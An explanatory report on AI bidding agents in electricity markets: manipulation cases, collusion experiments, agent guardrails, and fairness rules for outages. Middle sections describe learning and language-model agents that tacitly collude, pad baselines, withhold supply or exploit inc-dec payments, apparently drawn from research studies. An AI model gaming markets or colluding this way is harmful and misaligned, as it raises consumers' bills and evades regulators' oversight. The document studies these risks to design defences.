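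The largest case raises the harder question of whether a saving would have happened anyway. In April 2026 FERC (2026) ordered American Efficient and its affiliates to pay $722 million in penalties and return $410 million. The company had collected nearly $500 million for energy savings from efficient appliances and lighting, which it sold in the capacity markets of MISO and PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States. FERC found that the company paid retailers and manufacturers pennies or less for sales data, then claimed credit for savings it had played no part in producing.

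American Efficient denies wrongdoing. It argues that grid operators repeatedly approved its plans and that FERC is punishing conduct the markets had long allowed (Camacho, 2026, *FERC slaps energy efficiency company with record $1.1B fine*). The products existed and used less power, so the dispute is partly about the baseline, which is what shoppers would have bought without the company. The company's case is weaker for "historicals", its term for products sold before it had any agreement with the businesses that supplied the data.

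No court has yet ruled on the fraud finding. According to Carolina Journal's *Durham energy firm files bankruptcy after $1.1B FERC fraud order*, the company filed for bankruptcy on 18 July 2026 with liabilities of about $1.4 billion and assets of at most $10 million. FERC must sue in federal court to enforce an unpaid penalty, and the court would consider the evidence afresh. FERC's public records showed no such suit by 22 July, and the company's separate constitutional challenge was also unresolved. Stretto's *American Efficient* (2026) records that PJM asked the bankruptcy court in August to replace the company's management with a trustee.

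### Getting paid to solve a problem

Grid operators sometimes need a plant that the market wouldn't choose. They then top up its revenue with a make-whole payment to cover its costs. If the operator calculates those costs from the owner's offer, the owner can profit by raising the offer.

In the two-plant grid with 75 MW of demand, plant B has to run at its 40 MW minimum to support the voltage. Plant A sets the price at $20/MWh, so B earns $800 an hour from the market but costs $2,400 an hour to run. If B's owner offers its true cost of $60/MWh, a make-whole payment of $1,600 covers the difference. If the owner offers $90/MWh instead, the payment rises to $2,800 and B makes a profit of $1,200 an hour for the same electricity.

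JPMorgan's energy-trading subsidiary settled a case about make-whole payments in FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013). It had submitted uneconomic day-ahead bids for inefficient plants, expecting California's grid operator to issue special orders that qualified for these payments, according to JD Supra's *FERC Approves Enforcement Settlement Regarding California Bidding Practices*. FERC treated the bids as manipulation, even though they appeared to follow the market's rules and the payment formulas left no room for judgment. According to ABF Journal, the case involved 12 bidding strategies, and grid operators made four emergency rule changes. The subsidiary admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied the violations.

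Some owners can also create the problem that the operator pays to solve. Suppose the two-plant grid has one market price that does not account for the line's limit, and the operator corrects overloads afterwards. Demand is 100 MW and the line carries 70 MW. The market schedules 80 MW from A and 20 MW from B at $60/MWh, so the operator has to shift 10 MW of generation from A to B. It pays B $600 an hour, and A returns the $200 it saves on fuel, for a net cost of $400 an hour.

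Now add plant C, which can produce 10 MW at A's end of the line for $70/MWh. At a price of $60, its owner has no reason to run it. But the owner offers its power at $50, so the market schedules C for 10 MW and cuts B to 10 MW. The line is now overloaded by 20 MW. C's owner offers to return $25/MWh if the operator cancels C's output, more than A's $20, so the operator cancels all of C's output and 10 MW of A's.

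| | Without C | With C |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled overload | 10 MW | 20 MW |
| Operator pays B for extra output | $600 | $1,200 |
| Operator gets back from A and C | $200 | $450 |
| Net cost of correction | $400 | $750 |
| C's profit | – | $350 |
| Actual output of A, B and C | 70, 30, 0 MW | 70, 30, 0 MW |

The plants produce the same power in both columns, but consumers pay $350 an hour more, which goes to C even though it generates nothing. Traders call this inc-dec, for increment and decrement. In a memo of December 2000, lawyers for the energy trader Enron described a Californian scheme nicknamed Death Star that earned congestion payments without relieving any congestion. Scottish Renewables lists inc-dec trading among the challenges for markets that would manage constraints on Britain's grid.

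A battery in C's position can earn even more because, unlike a wind farm, it keeps its energy when the operator cancels its output and can sell that energy again in the next trading period. If it sells 10 MWh at £60/MWh and returns £20/MWh each time, it makes £400 a period without discharging. The British regulator, Ofgem, describes the practice in *Repetitive Re-trading (RRT) by electricity storage in transmission constraint periods* (2026), and Traders Union reports the cost in *Britain power market flaw adds £99mn to consumer bills*.

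### What agents learn in simulated markets

An agent can raise prices without exploiting a loophole if consumers can't do without its plant. In the two-plant grid with a full line, consumers need 30 MW from B whatever it charges. B earns no margin if it offers power at its true cost, but it would make $148,200 an hour if it offered at $5,000/MWh, the Texas price ceiling. An agent learning by trial and error would discover this quickly, since every increase in its offer raises its reward.

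Agents can also exploit market rules without machine learning. *Analyzing the Impact of Strategic Bidding on the Reserve Capacity* (2025) used conventional optimization to calculate the best bids for three power companies that anticipate how the market will respond. These bids raised both the companies' profits and consumers' bills.

Collusion is different because each company gives up a quick profit to keep prices high for all. It is tacit when the companies do this without an agreement. Suppose a company earns $100 a round while everyone keeps prices high, $150 in the round when it undercuts the others, and $60 a round after they retaliate by competing. With discount factor δ, staying in line pays if

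100/(1 − δ) ≥ 150 + 60·δ/(1 − δ), so δ ≥ 0.56.

An agent that values the next round at more than 56% of the present one does best by keeping prices high, provided the other agents would retaliate against a price cut.

*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) tested whether learning agents reach this outcome without being told to collude. Four agents, each running a generator, sold power on a seven-bus grid. Each saw only its own output, its own profit and the local prices, and had a discount factor of 0.99. The agents trained for 100,000 rounds in each of 18 markets, which varied in demand, differences in generating cost, and whether the lines had limits.

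Prices were only modestly above the competitive level in most markets without line limits, and substantially higher in markets with line limits. The generators had 157 MW of capacity for at most 96 MW of demand, so any three could have supplied everyone on a grid without line limits. Line limits left some consumers with fewer alternatives.

A high price alone doesn't prove collusion, so Seredyński and Tsaousoglou picked three suspicious markets and applied three tests:

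- They forced one agent to maximize its immediate profit. In two markets, others lowered their offers, which reduced its profit, and later returned to high offers.
- They retrained the agents with little memory and almost no weight on future profit. Offers stayed high overall, but the retaliation in those two markets disappeared.
- They let each agent in turn choose its best immediate response. In the same two markets, the first moves were profitable, but profits then generally fell below their original level.

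The third market failed all three tests, so its high prices probably came from the line limits. Even in the two markets that passed, the second test suggests market power explains part of the price. That result also means a designer can't bring prices down just by making agents short-sighted.

The experiment shows what can happen but gives little idea of how often. Demand and costs never changed, and 100,000 rounds of hourly auctions would take more than 11 years. The agents didn't communicate when bidding, but their training used joint market information that rival companies wouldn't normally share. The grid was adapted from one designed to allow strong collusion. On the other hand, each agent controlled only the slope of its offer curve, which may have hidden other strategies. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou call the results an "alarm bell" and say they are not conclusive.

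Language-model agents can coordinate through written messages. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) had five buyers and five sellers, all language models, trade a metal for 30 rounds. Sellers colluded significantly more when they could message each other. Mixing models from different developers didn't always reduce collusion, so a market can't rely on a variety of models to keep prices competitive. The models tested are now old, and the auction lacked the line limits and fixed demand that make electricity markets easier to exploit.

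An alternative supplier, which Plant B's customers lack, can limit how much sellers charge. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (2026) simulates a local auction in which ten homes with power to sell trade with ten buyers over 100 rounds. The utility buys power at 10 cents/kWh and sells it at 20 cents. Even perfectly coordinated sellers could not get more than 20 cents, because the buyers would buy from the utility instead.

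Benchmarks can also reward the wrong behaviour. In one task by Pan and colleagues, five power companies learn to bid with profit as the reward, and safety is measured only by line overloads. An agent that raises prices by withholding supply would score higher on profit and no worse on safety. Researchers who use this task to develop bidding agents should also report how far prices rise above the competitive level.

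### Real tests and proof of a contract

An aggregator that receives W a year for capacity it doesn't have will profit on average as long as W > q·F, where q is the chance of a real call or test in a year and F is the penalty for failing. With one call or test every five years, the penalty has to be more than five times the yearly payment to deter the fraud. Even that won't deter a company that can't pay the penalty, so testing more often is more reliable than raising the penalty.

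MISO tightened its rules in steps. The Voltus order records that a 2019 rule change made participants choose between a real test and a heavier penalty for failing to deliver. Participants who expected no call could still easily choose to skip the test and risk the penalty. In October 2021 MISO began requiring aggregators to upload the signature pages of their contracts. In November 2025 FERC accepted stricter conditions for skipping a real test, according to Troutman Energy Report.

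A signature shows that a customer agreed to cut 1 MW, and a test shows whether it can. The operator should choose the hour of the test, because the aggregator's agent could pick a day when the customer's factory is closed and already using little power.

Neither check would have settled the American Efficient dispute, because no one can switch on an efficient refrigerator's savings for a test. Before a market starts paying for such savings, it needs a rule for deciding whether the seller caused them.

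### Baselines that are harder to move

Averaging over more days makes padding more expensive. With a 30-day average, the home in the example needs more than six events to profit. But older days are less like the event day, so an honest home's baseline becomes less accurate.

Many programs instead adjust the baseline based on the home's consumption shortly before the event, because a hot day raises everyone's consumption. This makes the baseline more accurate but much easier to exploit. An agent that knows a two-hour event is coming can spend $0.20 on an extra 1 kWh during the adjustment hour, which may increase the payment by $2. The adjustment hour should therefore end before the operator announces the event.

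A control group lets the operator measure demand reductions without relying on each home's own history. The operator randomly chooses which 1,000 of 2,000 similar homes to call on to cut demand, then pays for the difference in electricity use between the two groups. One household can hardly move the average of 1,000 homes, but an aggregator that controls both groups can raise the use of all the uncalled homes. Running each of them 1 kWh higher during the event costs $200 and earns $1,000, while adding 1 MW of demand during a shortage. The control homes should belong to other companies, or the aggregator's agent shouldn't know which ones they are.

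### Paying for what the meter shows

Measured delivery is a better basis for payment than an estimate from old data, but it gives leverage to whoever owns the meters. PJM requires aggregators in its main demand-response program to submit hourly data for every customer with a smart meter, and allows statistical sampling only for homes without one. Voltus and Mission:data, a group that campaigns for access to energy data, complained that independent aggregators can't get the data in bulk, while those affiliated with a utility can.

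FERC's *Order Granting Complaint in Part and Establishing Paper Hearing Procedures* (2026) sets out the complainants' evidence. Voltus signed up nearly 20,000 homes in one utility's area, where the online tool handles ten accounts at a time. Two other utilities charge $50 per data request, which may be more than a home earns in a year. The complainants estimate that the rule keeps out at least 4.9 GW of flexible demand from thermostats alone. In July 2026 FERC granted part of the complaint and opened a hearing on what should replace the rule.

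Voltus argues that sampling is accurate enough because combining 100 homes reduces a meter error of ±2% to about ±0.2%. The arithmetic is right for random errors, which shrink with the square root of the number of homes (2%/√100 = 0.2%), but averaging doesn't remove deliberate errors. If an agent pads every baseline by 1 kWh, the average is still 1 kWh too high, however many homes are included. The aggregator also must not be able to choose which homes are sampled.

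When the product is a battery's output, a separate meter on the battery removes the need for a baseline. For other loads, the customer can promise to stay below a fixed level during an event, so the operator needs only the meter reading to check compliance. The operator must still decide how much to pay for the promise, since a factory that would have used less than the limit anyway provides no reduction.

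A market can also set prices that match the physical limit more closely. With locational prices, plant C in the congestion example would receive $20/MWh at its end of the line, far below its $70 cost, and would have no reason to sell. Until a market changes its rules, its operator can correct faulty payments afterwards. California recalculated payments affected by a flaw in its make-whole formula, which certain bidding practices had made worse. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Grants CAISO's Request for Declaratory Order* (2013) put the expected repayments at $52 million. Recalculating a payment doesn't require proof of what a trader or an agent intended.

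### Conduct limits inside the agent

A company that deploys a bidding agent can rule out known exploits before the market does. Four limits cover most of the cases here:

- The agent may sell only capacity with a signed contract and a passed test behind it. This would have blocked Ketchup Caddy's sales.
- The objective treats the baseline as fixed, so that changing it earns nothing. For a learning agent, the designer also has to remove the gain from padding from the reward.
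- Each offer has to make sense if the market accepts it and nobody cancels it. C's $50 offer fails because delivering the power would cost $70.
- Offers may exceed cost by only a set margin. With a 10% limit, plant B could ask for $66/MWh.

As with physical limits, a separate check on each offer should enforce these limits, not just a penalty in the reward. The third limit needs exceptions. A plant may reasonably sell at a loss for an hour to avoid the cost of shutting down and restarting, and a solar plant with a subsidy may accept a negative price. The fourth depends on an honest estimate of cost. For a battery, that cost includes the profit it gives up by selling now instead of later.

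Agents from competing companies should also have no private channel to each other and shouldn't train on shared information about one another's bids. This removes the easiest route to collusion, though the agents in the power-market experiment didn't need messages to collude. Before launch, a company can have an agent search the market's rules for loopholes and report any it finds to the operator.

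### What the law requires of an algorithm

FERC's rule against manipulation applies whether a person or a program places the bid. It covers deceptive schemes, false statements and misleading omissions, and it can apply to trades that break no specific market rule. But the conduct must be reckless, knowing or intentional. FERC often infers that state of mind from circumstances, but in the Ketchup Caddy case it had an admission.

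That requirement is hard to apply to an agent that discovers an exploit by trial and error. If nobody at the company understood the strategy, FERC might have to argue that deploying the agent without adequate checks was reckless. The company's defense would be much weaker if staff had seen the unusual profits and left the agent running. Designers should therefore expect the agent's logs, test results and internal warnings to become evidence.

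The European Union's wholesale energy regulation, REMIT, amended in 2024, requires companies that use algorithmic trading to have risk controls and trading limits, notify regulators that they trade this way and keep records. Its definition of manipulation includes orders that are likely to send misleading signals, so a regulator doesn't always have to show intent. These duties make an exploit easier to trace, but they don't specify which profitable strategies a designer should treat as acceptable.

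Some British power plants announce during the day that they won't run, and the grid operator then has to pay them to come back. A plant with a minimum output of 40 MW and a minimum running time of six hours can make the operator buy 240 MWh to cover one difficult hour. Ofgem's *Final Decision to introduce Standard Licence Condition 20B* (2023) adds a limit on outcomes by prohibiting generators from using such inflexibility to obtain an "excessive benefit". Power Technology's *Ofgem calls for electricity generator to pay £23.6m fine* shows that the regulator also acts on other licence breaches. Ofgem had already fined two generators £6.12 million and £9.78 million that year.

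A ban on excessive benefit suits AI agents better than a test of intent, because a regulator can calculate a plant's costs and revenue without knowing why the agent bid as it did. But "excessive" is vague, so the company has to choose a numerical limit for the agent. If it is slightly too high, the agent will bid up to it every time.

### Where legitimate arbitrage ends

Grids depend on arbitrage, which means buying electricity when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive. A battery that charges at noon and discharges in the evening profits by moving energy to when people need it. Markets also pay companies to respond to problems, so earning money from a shortage or an overloaded line isn't suspicious in itself.

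Most of the examples can be told apart by asking whether the action would still make sense without the special payment it attracts and, if not, whether the grid gets the service that the payment is for.

| Action | Worthwhile without the special payment? | Does the grid get the service? |
|---|---|---|
| Battery buys at $0.20/kWh and sells at $0.50 | Yes | No special service involved |
| Home uses 1 kWh less during an event | No | Yes |
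| Home uses 1 kWh more on ten earlier days | No | No |
| C sells power and returns $25/MWh when cancelled | No | No, C created the extra overload |
| B offers at $5,000/MWh | Yes | No special service involved |

Two "no" answers are a good reason to block an action. But the questions miss the problem in the last row, where B delivers real power at a price 83 times its cost. Only a limit on B's offer or more competition would help. Some economists would allow high offers in a genuine shortage because the profits pay for new plants. That argument is weak for B, because its profit comes from a full line and would be just as large on a day with plenty of power at the other end.

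FERC prohibits conduct aimed at "impairing, obstructing, or defeating a well-functioning market". Companies can fairly object that nobody can write this phrase as a constraint, and that a regulator who punishes bids allowed by the rules leaves honest traders unsure which bids are safe. The case for a broad standard is that rules always have gaps, and an optimizer can search for them faster than an operator can file emergency changes.

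If it is still unclear whether a strategy is acceptable, the safest course is to describe it to the market operator and wait for a written answer before the agent uses it. The description has to explain how the strategy makes money. Voltus asked whether it had to show contracts when registering customers and was told it didn't, but that answer didn't permit it to register customers who had never agreed.

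## Dividing costs and outages fairly among consumers

An optimizer can satisfy every limit and market rule, use an accurate value of lost load, and still cut off the same neighbourhood in every shortage. This can happen because its objective adds up everyone's losses, and the total can be the same whether those losses are spread across many people or concentrated on a few.

### Why the cheapest plan keeps choosing the same people

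Suppose a grid has three districts with equal demand. A megawatt-hour of lost supply costs $5,000 in district X, $10,000 in Y and $20,000 in Z. The operator has to cut 30 MWh four times a year. The cheapest plan cuts X every time, because the objective doesn't include earlier cuts.

| Plan | Cut from X | Cut from Y | Cut from Z | Total cost | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 120 MWh | 0 | 0 | $600,000 | – |
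| Cap of 60 MWh per district | 60 MWh | 60 MWh | 0 | $900,000 | $300,000 (50%) |
| Equal dollar losses | 69 MWh | 34 MWh | 17 MWh | $1.03 million | $430,000 (71%) |
| Equal energy | 40 MWh | 40 MWh | 40 MWh | $1.4 million | $800,000 (133%) |

The price of fairness is how much more an allocation that meets a fairness rule costs in total than the cheapest allocation. The cap adds the least cost of the three fairness rules here because it still spares Z, where cuts do the most damage.

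The districts don't have to differ much for this to happen. If Y's value were $5,001, the optimizer would still take all 120 MWh from X. *Fair Division Algorithms for Electricity Distribution* (2022) describes the same pattern in earlier research, where linear optimization cut power to very few places but cut it completely or almost completely. Cutting everyone by the same percentage avoided this but shed far more load than necessary.

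Human decisions can produce unequal outages too. In the Texas blackouts of February 2021, about 47% of people in areas with a high minority share lost power, compared with 10% to 11% in predominantly white areas, according to the Rockefeller Foundation. Later estimates from satellite images of lights at night show a smaller gap, with people in high-minority areas 1.5 to 3 times as likely to lose power. One possible reason is that utilities spare circuits serving hospitals, police stations and water plants during rolling blackouts, so the location of these facilities affects who loses power. An optimizer with the same list of protected circuits could reproduce the pattern whatever its objective.

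Researchers use two versions of the price of fairness, which can differ by a factor of ten. If a fair plan raises unserved energy from 10 to 15 MWh out of a total demand of 100 MWh, the price is 50% when calculated as the increase in unserved energy, but 5.6% when calculated as the decrease in served energy, which falls from 90 to 85 MWh. Anyone who reports a price of fairness should therefore state which version they used.

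### Five rules and what they treat as equal

Let xᵢ be the energy cut from district i, dᵢ its demand, and uᵢ = 1 − xᵢ/dᵢ the fraction of its demand that the grid still serves.

| Rule | Formula | What it treats as equal |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | xᵢ/dᵢ is the same for every district | Each district's percentage loss |
| Protecting the worst-off | maximize the smallest uᵢ | Nothing, but the least-served district comes first |
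| Proportional fairness | maximize Σ log uᵢ | A 1% change in any district's supply |
| Limit on an inequality index | G(x) ≤ g | A megawatt-hour lost in any district |
| Cap over time | Σₜ xᵢₜ ≤ K for every district | The most that any district can lose |

G is usually the Gini index,

G = Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / ((n − 1)·Σ xᵢ),

where the upper sum covers every pair of the n districts. It is 0 when all cuts are equal and 1 when one district takes everything. In the example, the cheapest plan scores 1, the cap 0.5 and equal energy 0.

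Proportional fairness and protecting the worst-off lead to different allocations when some places are harder to supply. Suppose a near and a remote district each need 120 MWh, and each megawatt-hour sent to the remote district uses line capacity that could have delivered 3 MWh to the near one. If the remote district gets nothing, the near one can receive at most 120 MWh.

| Rule | Near district gets | Remote district gets | Total |
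|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 120 MWh | 0 | 120 MWh |
| Proportional fairness | 60 MWh | 20 MWh | 80 MWh |
| Protecting the worst-off | 30 MWh | 30 MWh | 60 MWh |

Proportional fairness gives the near district 60 megawatt-hours and the remote district 20, because at that split one more megawatt-hour for the remote district would raise its supply by 5% and lower the near district's by 5%.

All three rows belong to one family, called α-fairness:

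maximize Σ uᵢ^(1−α) / (1 − α).

Setting α to 0 gives the largest total, values approaching 1 give proportional fairness, and very large values protect the worst-off. *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning* (de Carvalho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) prints the exponent as α − 1 instead of 1 − α in its table of formulas. With α at 2, that version would maximize −Σuᵢ, which is highest when nobody has any power.

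The same rule can also give opposite results depending on whether it is applied to energy, hours, money or harm. Suppose an operator has to cut 120 MWh from two zones, one using 10 MW and the other 30 MW, and can only switch off a whole zone. Equal hours means three hours each, so the small zone loses 30 MWh and the large one 90 MWh. Equal energy means 60 MWh each, so the small zone is dark for six hours and the large one for two. Equal hours is the better rule for households, because people experience an outage by how long it lasts.

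*Optimal Rotational Load Shedding via Bilinear Integer Programming* (2018) simulated planned outages under two kinds of schedule, one giving every zone equal outage hours and the other cutting equal energy from each zone. The equal-hours schedule cost 465,640 units, 29% more than the cheapest plan. Cutting equal energy meant fewer outages in zones that use more power.

### What fairness rules did to simulated blackouts

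A common way to protect particular consumers from outages is to put a higher weight on their supply. Sundar, Deka and Bent (2023), in *Fairly Extreme*, show why this doesn't spread power cuts evenly. They simulated 9,765 combinations of damaged lines on a small grid with ten loads. Minimizing the total power cut gave an average Gini index of 0.86, where 0 is perfectly equal. Doubling the weight on two loads lowered the index only to 0.85, because the cuts moved to other loads.

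They then added a constraint that sets a minimum level of fairness ε, from 0 (no requirement) to 1 (identical cuts):

(1 − ε + ε√n)·√(Σ xᵢ²) ≤ Σ xᵢ.

The cap in the three-district example scores 0.57 on this scale. Stricter levels spread the cuts more widely but increased their total, and some scenarios had no solution.

| Minimum fairness ε | Largest increase in the total cut | Scenarios with no solution |
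|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 142% | 0 |
| 0.7 | 234% | 813 |
| 0.9 | 402% | 1,715 |

Identical cuts were possible in only 634 scenarios, because damaged lines often leave no way to share the loss. The increases are worst cases, so they are compatible with what *Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization* (2024) found, that a fairness term based on the Gini index may raise the total only marginally. Weights also worked well alongside the constraint, reducing the two priority loads' share of the cuts from 18% to 2.5% at ε = 0.6.

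Sundar and colleagues also tried minimizing the sum of the cuts, each raised to a power p, which penalizes large cuts more heavily. With p at 10, the total cut in one scenario was more than 7,000 times the minimum. This was probably a numerical problem, because a cut of 0.1 adds only 0.1¹⁰, or one ten-billionth, to the sum, so removing it barely lowers the sum.

A badly chosen fairness term can also make the optimizer cut people off without benefiting anyone. *Sharing the Load* (Kody, West and Molzahn, 2022) simulated ten days of wildfire shutoffs, in which a utility switches off lines that might start a fire. It used a 73-bus test grid with Californian demand data and fire-risk forecasts from June 2021.

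| Objective | Demand cut | Wildfire risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 13.7% | 92.8% |
| Higher penalty where past cuts were larger | 14.7% | 92.5% |
| Smallest gap between the most and least affected places | 43.7% | 92.5% |

The last objective tripled the cuts without reducing the fire risk. Kody and colleagues suspect that the solver narrowed the gap by cutting power to places it could have supplied. In the three-district grid, cutting 30 MWh from X alone leaves a gap of 30 MWh, and cutting 30 MWh from each of the other two districts as well would close it. Minimizing the Gini index can lead to the same unnecessary cuts. Protecting the worst-off is safer, provided that a second step minimizes the total cut without making the worst-off any worse off.

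The penalty on past cuts worked much better, and it is easy to add to a dispatch objective. Suppose the operator adds $200 to a district's value of lost load for each megawatt-hour it has already lost. X takes the first cut, which raises its value to 5,000 + 200 × 30 = $11,000. Y then takes the second cut at $10,000, X the third and Y the fourth. This gives the same result as the 60 MWh cap, but the operator didn't have to know how many shortages were coming.

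How quickly the penalty fades also matters. Kody and colleagues reduced the weight of past cuts by 10% a day, which suits a ten-day test. Over a whole fire season, a cut from a month earlier would keep only 4% of its original weight, and the optimizer could soon cut power to the same town again.

### Repair crews after a storm

The order of repairs can matter more than how an operator shares out power. In *Restoring Power Fairly*, Mao, Mehrani and colleagues (2026) modelled a 33-bus local grid with six broken lines, ten repair workers and a 24-hour horizon. The cheapest plan left one area completely dark for 17 hours because it had little demand and no generation of its own. Sharing power differently afterwards could not make up for those hours. A plan that protected the worst-off repaired this area earlier and shortened its blackout to 10 hours, but another area had deeper cuts in the evening.

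That plan raised the cost by 52% but reduced the energy served by only 5.8%. The least-served bus got the equivalent of 7 hours of its normal supply under the cheapest plan and 14 under the plan that protected the worst-off. When Mao and colleagues limited the extra cost to 25%, the least-served bus got 10 hours and the cost rose by 8.6%. The first three extra hours therefore added much less to the cost than the next four, which is a good reason to try several cost limits before deciding that fairness is too expensive.

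Proportional fairness without a cost limit did worse on both counts, giving that bus 9 hours for 54% more. The formula scores the percentage served at every bus, regardless of size, so it can favour a plan that loses a lot of energy at large buses.

Mao and colleagues also scored places from 1 to 5 for vulnerability and gave priority to those with higher scores. Within one connected area, a bus with a score of 5 kept full service while two with a score of 1 took more of the cuts, and the repair schedule did not change. The scores were random, so the test shows that the method can redirect power but not how it would affect real communities.

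A fair rule can even reduce the total loss if it replaces a poor one. In *Human-Aware Power Restoration for Fair Outage Experience in Distribution Systems* (2026), an order of repairs based on equity ended a 30-day simulation with about 2% of load unserved, compared with 12% for an order based on distance. Distance is a simple rule, not the best possible plan, so the equity-based order may still leave more load unserved than the best plan would.

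Agents trained to restore power may have no fairness term in their reward. In *Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization for Power Distribution System Restoration* (Dolatyabi, Farajzadeh Bavil and Khodayar, 2025), agents earned a reward for restored power multiplied by a priority from 1 to 10, with penalties for electrical losses and broken limits. They used about 96% of the available generation on both test grids, but on the larger grid this was only 2.3 MW for 25 MW of demand, so about nine-tenths of demand went unserved. The reward doesn't distinguish between rotating the supply among customers with the same priority and leaving the same ones without power throughout.

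### Sharing the loss of solar power

When too much solar power pushes up the voltage on a street, the network operator has to curtail some of it. Suppose home 1 can generate 10 kW and uses 1 kW, while home 2 can generate 6 kW and uses 3 kW. Together they could export 12 kW, but the network can take only 6 kW. At least four rules for dividing the curtailment between them could be considered fair.

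| What the homes have in common | Home 1 exports | Home 2 exports |
|---|---|---|
| Each gives up 3 kW | 6 kW | 0 |
| Each generates 62.5% of its potential | 5.25 kW | 0.75 kW |
| Each exports 50% of its potential exports | 4.5 kW | 1.5 kW |
| Each exports the same amount | 3 kW | 3 kW |

Matt, Shilov and Bolognani (2026), in *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment*, show that all four are versions of one rule. Each home gets the same fraction λ of the distance between a guaranteed minimum and a best case:

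λ = (xᵢ − minimumᵢ) / (best caseᵢ − minimumᵢ),

where xᵢ is now the home's permitted generation. In the third row, the minimum is the home's own consumption and the best case is its full potential. The disagreement is therefore about what people are entitled to, and no fairness index can settle it.

Matt and colleagues compared these rules on a model of a Swiss neighbourhood with five solar owners. Minimizing total curtailment wasted the least energy but treated the owners very unequally, depending on their electrical distance from the substation. Learning agents can also treat customers unequally. In *Fair Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for PV Active Control in LV Distribution Networks* (2024), agents with and without a fairness term all fixed the voltage problems, but those trained to minimize curtailment often curtailed some customers more than others.

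Measurements from real homes show a similar inequality. Among 1,300 South Australian households, those with only solar panels lost an average of 1.5% of their generation and those with batteries lost 0.2%, but some lost up to 25%, according to pv magazine's *Distributed PV, battery storage curtailment in low-voltage networks* (2023). The researchers traced the larger losses to wiring and connection faults and to high voltage settings at local substations. They also suspected that homes at the end of a line lose more, but lacked the location data to check. The network company should look for faults before it asks a home's neighbours to give up output, because a fairness term in the optimizer can't repair a faulty connection.

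De Carvalho and colleagues report that the burden of fair curtailment typically falls on network companies, through higher operating costs or less renewable energy. Owners in well-connected places also bear some of it when they export less so that others can export more.

### Who gets paid for flexibility

In a flexibility program, the households the optimizer chooses most often may be better off than the others, because they receive the payments. An aggregator that maximizes short-term profit first calls on the homes that accept the lowest payments. Chen and Xu (2026) note in *Fairness as an Investment* that higher-income households often have more batteries and electric cars and may be willing to supply flexibility for less.

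Chen and Xu limited the gap between the amounts of energy an aggregator takes from the most and least used homes. Suppose the most profitable schedule takes 5 kWh from one home and nothing from another, and the rule allows a gap of 2 kWh. The aggregator can take 3.5 and 1.5 kWh instead. If the second home can supply only 1 kWh, a strict rule limits the first to 3 kWh, and the aggregator falls 1 kWh short. A flexible version of the rule lets the gap widen to 3 kWh, so the aggregator can take 4 and 1 kWh and deliver all 5 kWh.

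A simulation of 225 events with 257 Norwegian households used data from a field experiment. Households that had responded more in the recent past also made larger reductions, so in the model, using a home more often makes it more available later. Under that assumption, moderate fairness raised the aggregator's long-run profit, while a strict rule could lower it. The flexible version was more profitable than the strict one at every setting and almost as equal.

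The profit result is less certain than the mechanism. Keen households may respond more often and more strongly, in which case calling on reluctant ones wouldn't make them keen. Chen and Xu also multiplied wholesale prices by about 40 to bring them to the level of program payments. When they weakened the assumed effect of past participation, even the flexible rule lost money at strict settings.

Households with no demand to shift can end up subsidizing the others. Suppose 30 of 100 homes earn $100 a year for flexibility, and the utility recovers the $3,000 by adding $30 to every bill. If the program avoids $5,000 of network costs, and every home saves an equal share, each of the other 70 homes saves $50 and is $20 better off after the $30 charge. If it avoids only $2,000, each is $10 worse off. The designer should check the bills of inflexible households separately, because the average bill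 across all 100 homes falls in both cases.

### Does a low value mean a small loss?

The strongest objection to the cheapest plan is that willingness to pay reflects income as well as harm. Let hᵢ be the harm from losing a megawatt-hour and mᵢ how much an extra dollar matters to people in district i. The value they state is roughly

vᵢ = hᵢ/mᵢ.

Suppose an outage does the same harm in all three districts, but a dollar matters four times as much in X as in Z, and twice as much in Y as in Z. That difference alone would produce values of $5,000 in X, $10,000 in Y and $20,000 in Z. Every plan in the first table would then do the same total harm, so equal energy would do no extra harm despite its $800,000 price. But if Z's value is higher because outages damage machinery there, the $800,000 is a real loss.

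Matt and colleagues avoid the problem by not comparing the value of a kilowatt-hour between households. They don't need to estimate anyone's preferences, but their choice of a minimum and a best case still determines who gets more. For load shedding, it is simpler to use one value for all households and change it only for documented differences in harm, such as dangerous heat. Businesses can keep separate values.

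Many economists would reply that the operator should choose the cheapest plan and compensate the losers. Compared with cutting equal energy from each district, always cutting X costs X another 80 × 5,000 = $400,000 and saves Y and Z 40 × 10,000 + 40 × 20,000 = $1.2 million. If Y and Z pay X $600,000, X is $200,000 better off than with equal cuts and Y and Z together are $600,000 better off, which no fairness constraint can match.

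The argument is right when the payment is actually made, covers the harm and goes to people who agreed to the deal. An objective that only assumes compensation produces the same schedule as one that ignores fairness. The payment also has to reach the households that lost power, and a payment based on X's average value would still leave some of them worse off. *Fair Division Algorithms for Electricity Distribution* describes a scheme in which software agents at each location calculate the cut and the compensation in real time. The scheme would need the same checks against inflated claims as any other demand-response program.

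### People whom a price cannot protect

Valuing lost electricity per megawatt-hour gives almost no protection to someone who depends on a small medical device. If the device draws 0.3 kW, an hour without it counts as $1.50 at $5,000/MWh and $6 at $20,000/MWh. Raising the value for the whole district wouldn't help much, because a breathing aid and a television would still have the same value per megawatt-hour.

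Long outages often occur in places where many people use medical equipment at home. *Spatiotemporal distribution of power outages with climate events and social vulnerability* found that more than 70% of the 2,447 US counties it covered had at least one outage of eight hours or longer from 2018 to 2020. Many counties in Louisiana and Arkansas had both frequent long outages and high use of home medical equipment. *Reinforcement Learning for Public Safety Power Shutoffs Under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (2026) cites evidence that power shutoffs to prevent wildfires disproportionately affect medically vulnerable and low-income people.

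Safety during an outage can depend on water as well as power. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* compared nursing homes after the 2021 Texas storm. Mortality among long-stay residents was 0.6 percentage points higher in homes that lost both power and water than in homes that lost neither, after adjusting for earlier differences. Homes that lost only power showed no significant difference. The estimate is imprecise (the range is 0.04 to 1.16 points), but it suggests that an operator who protects a nursing home's circuit should also check the power supply to its water system.

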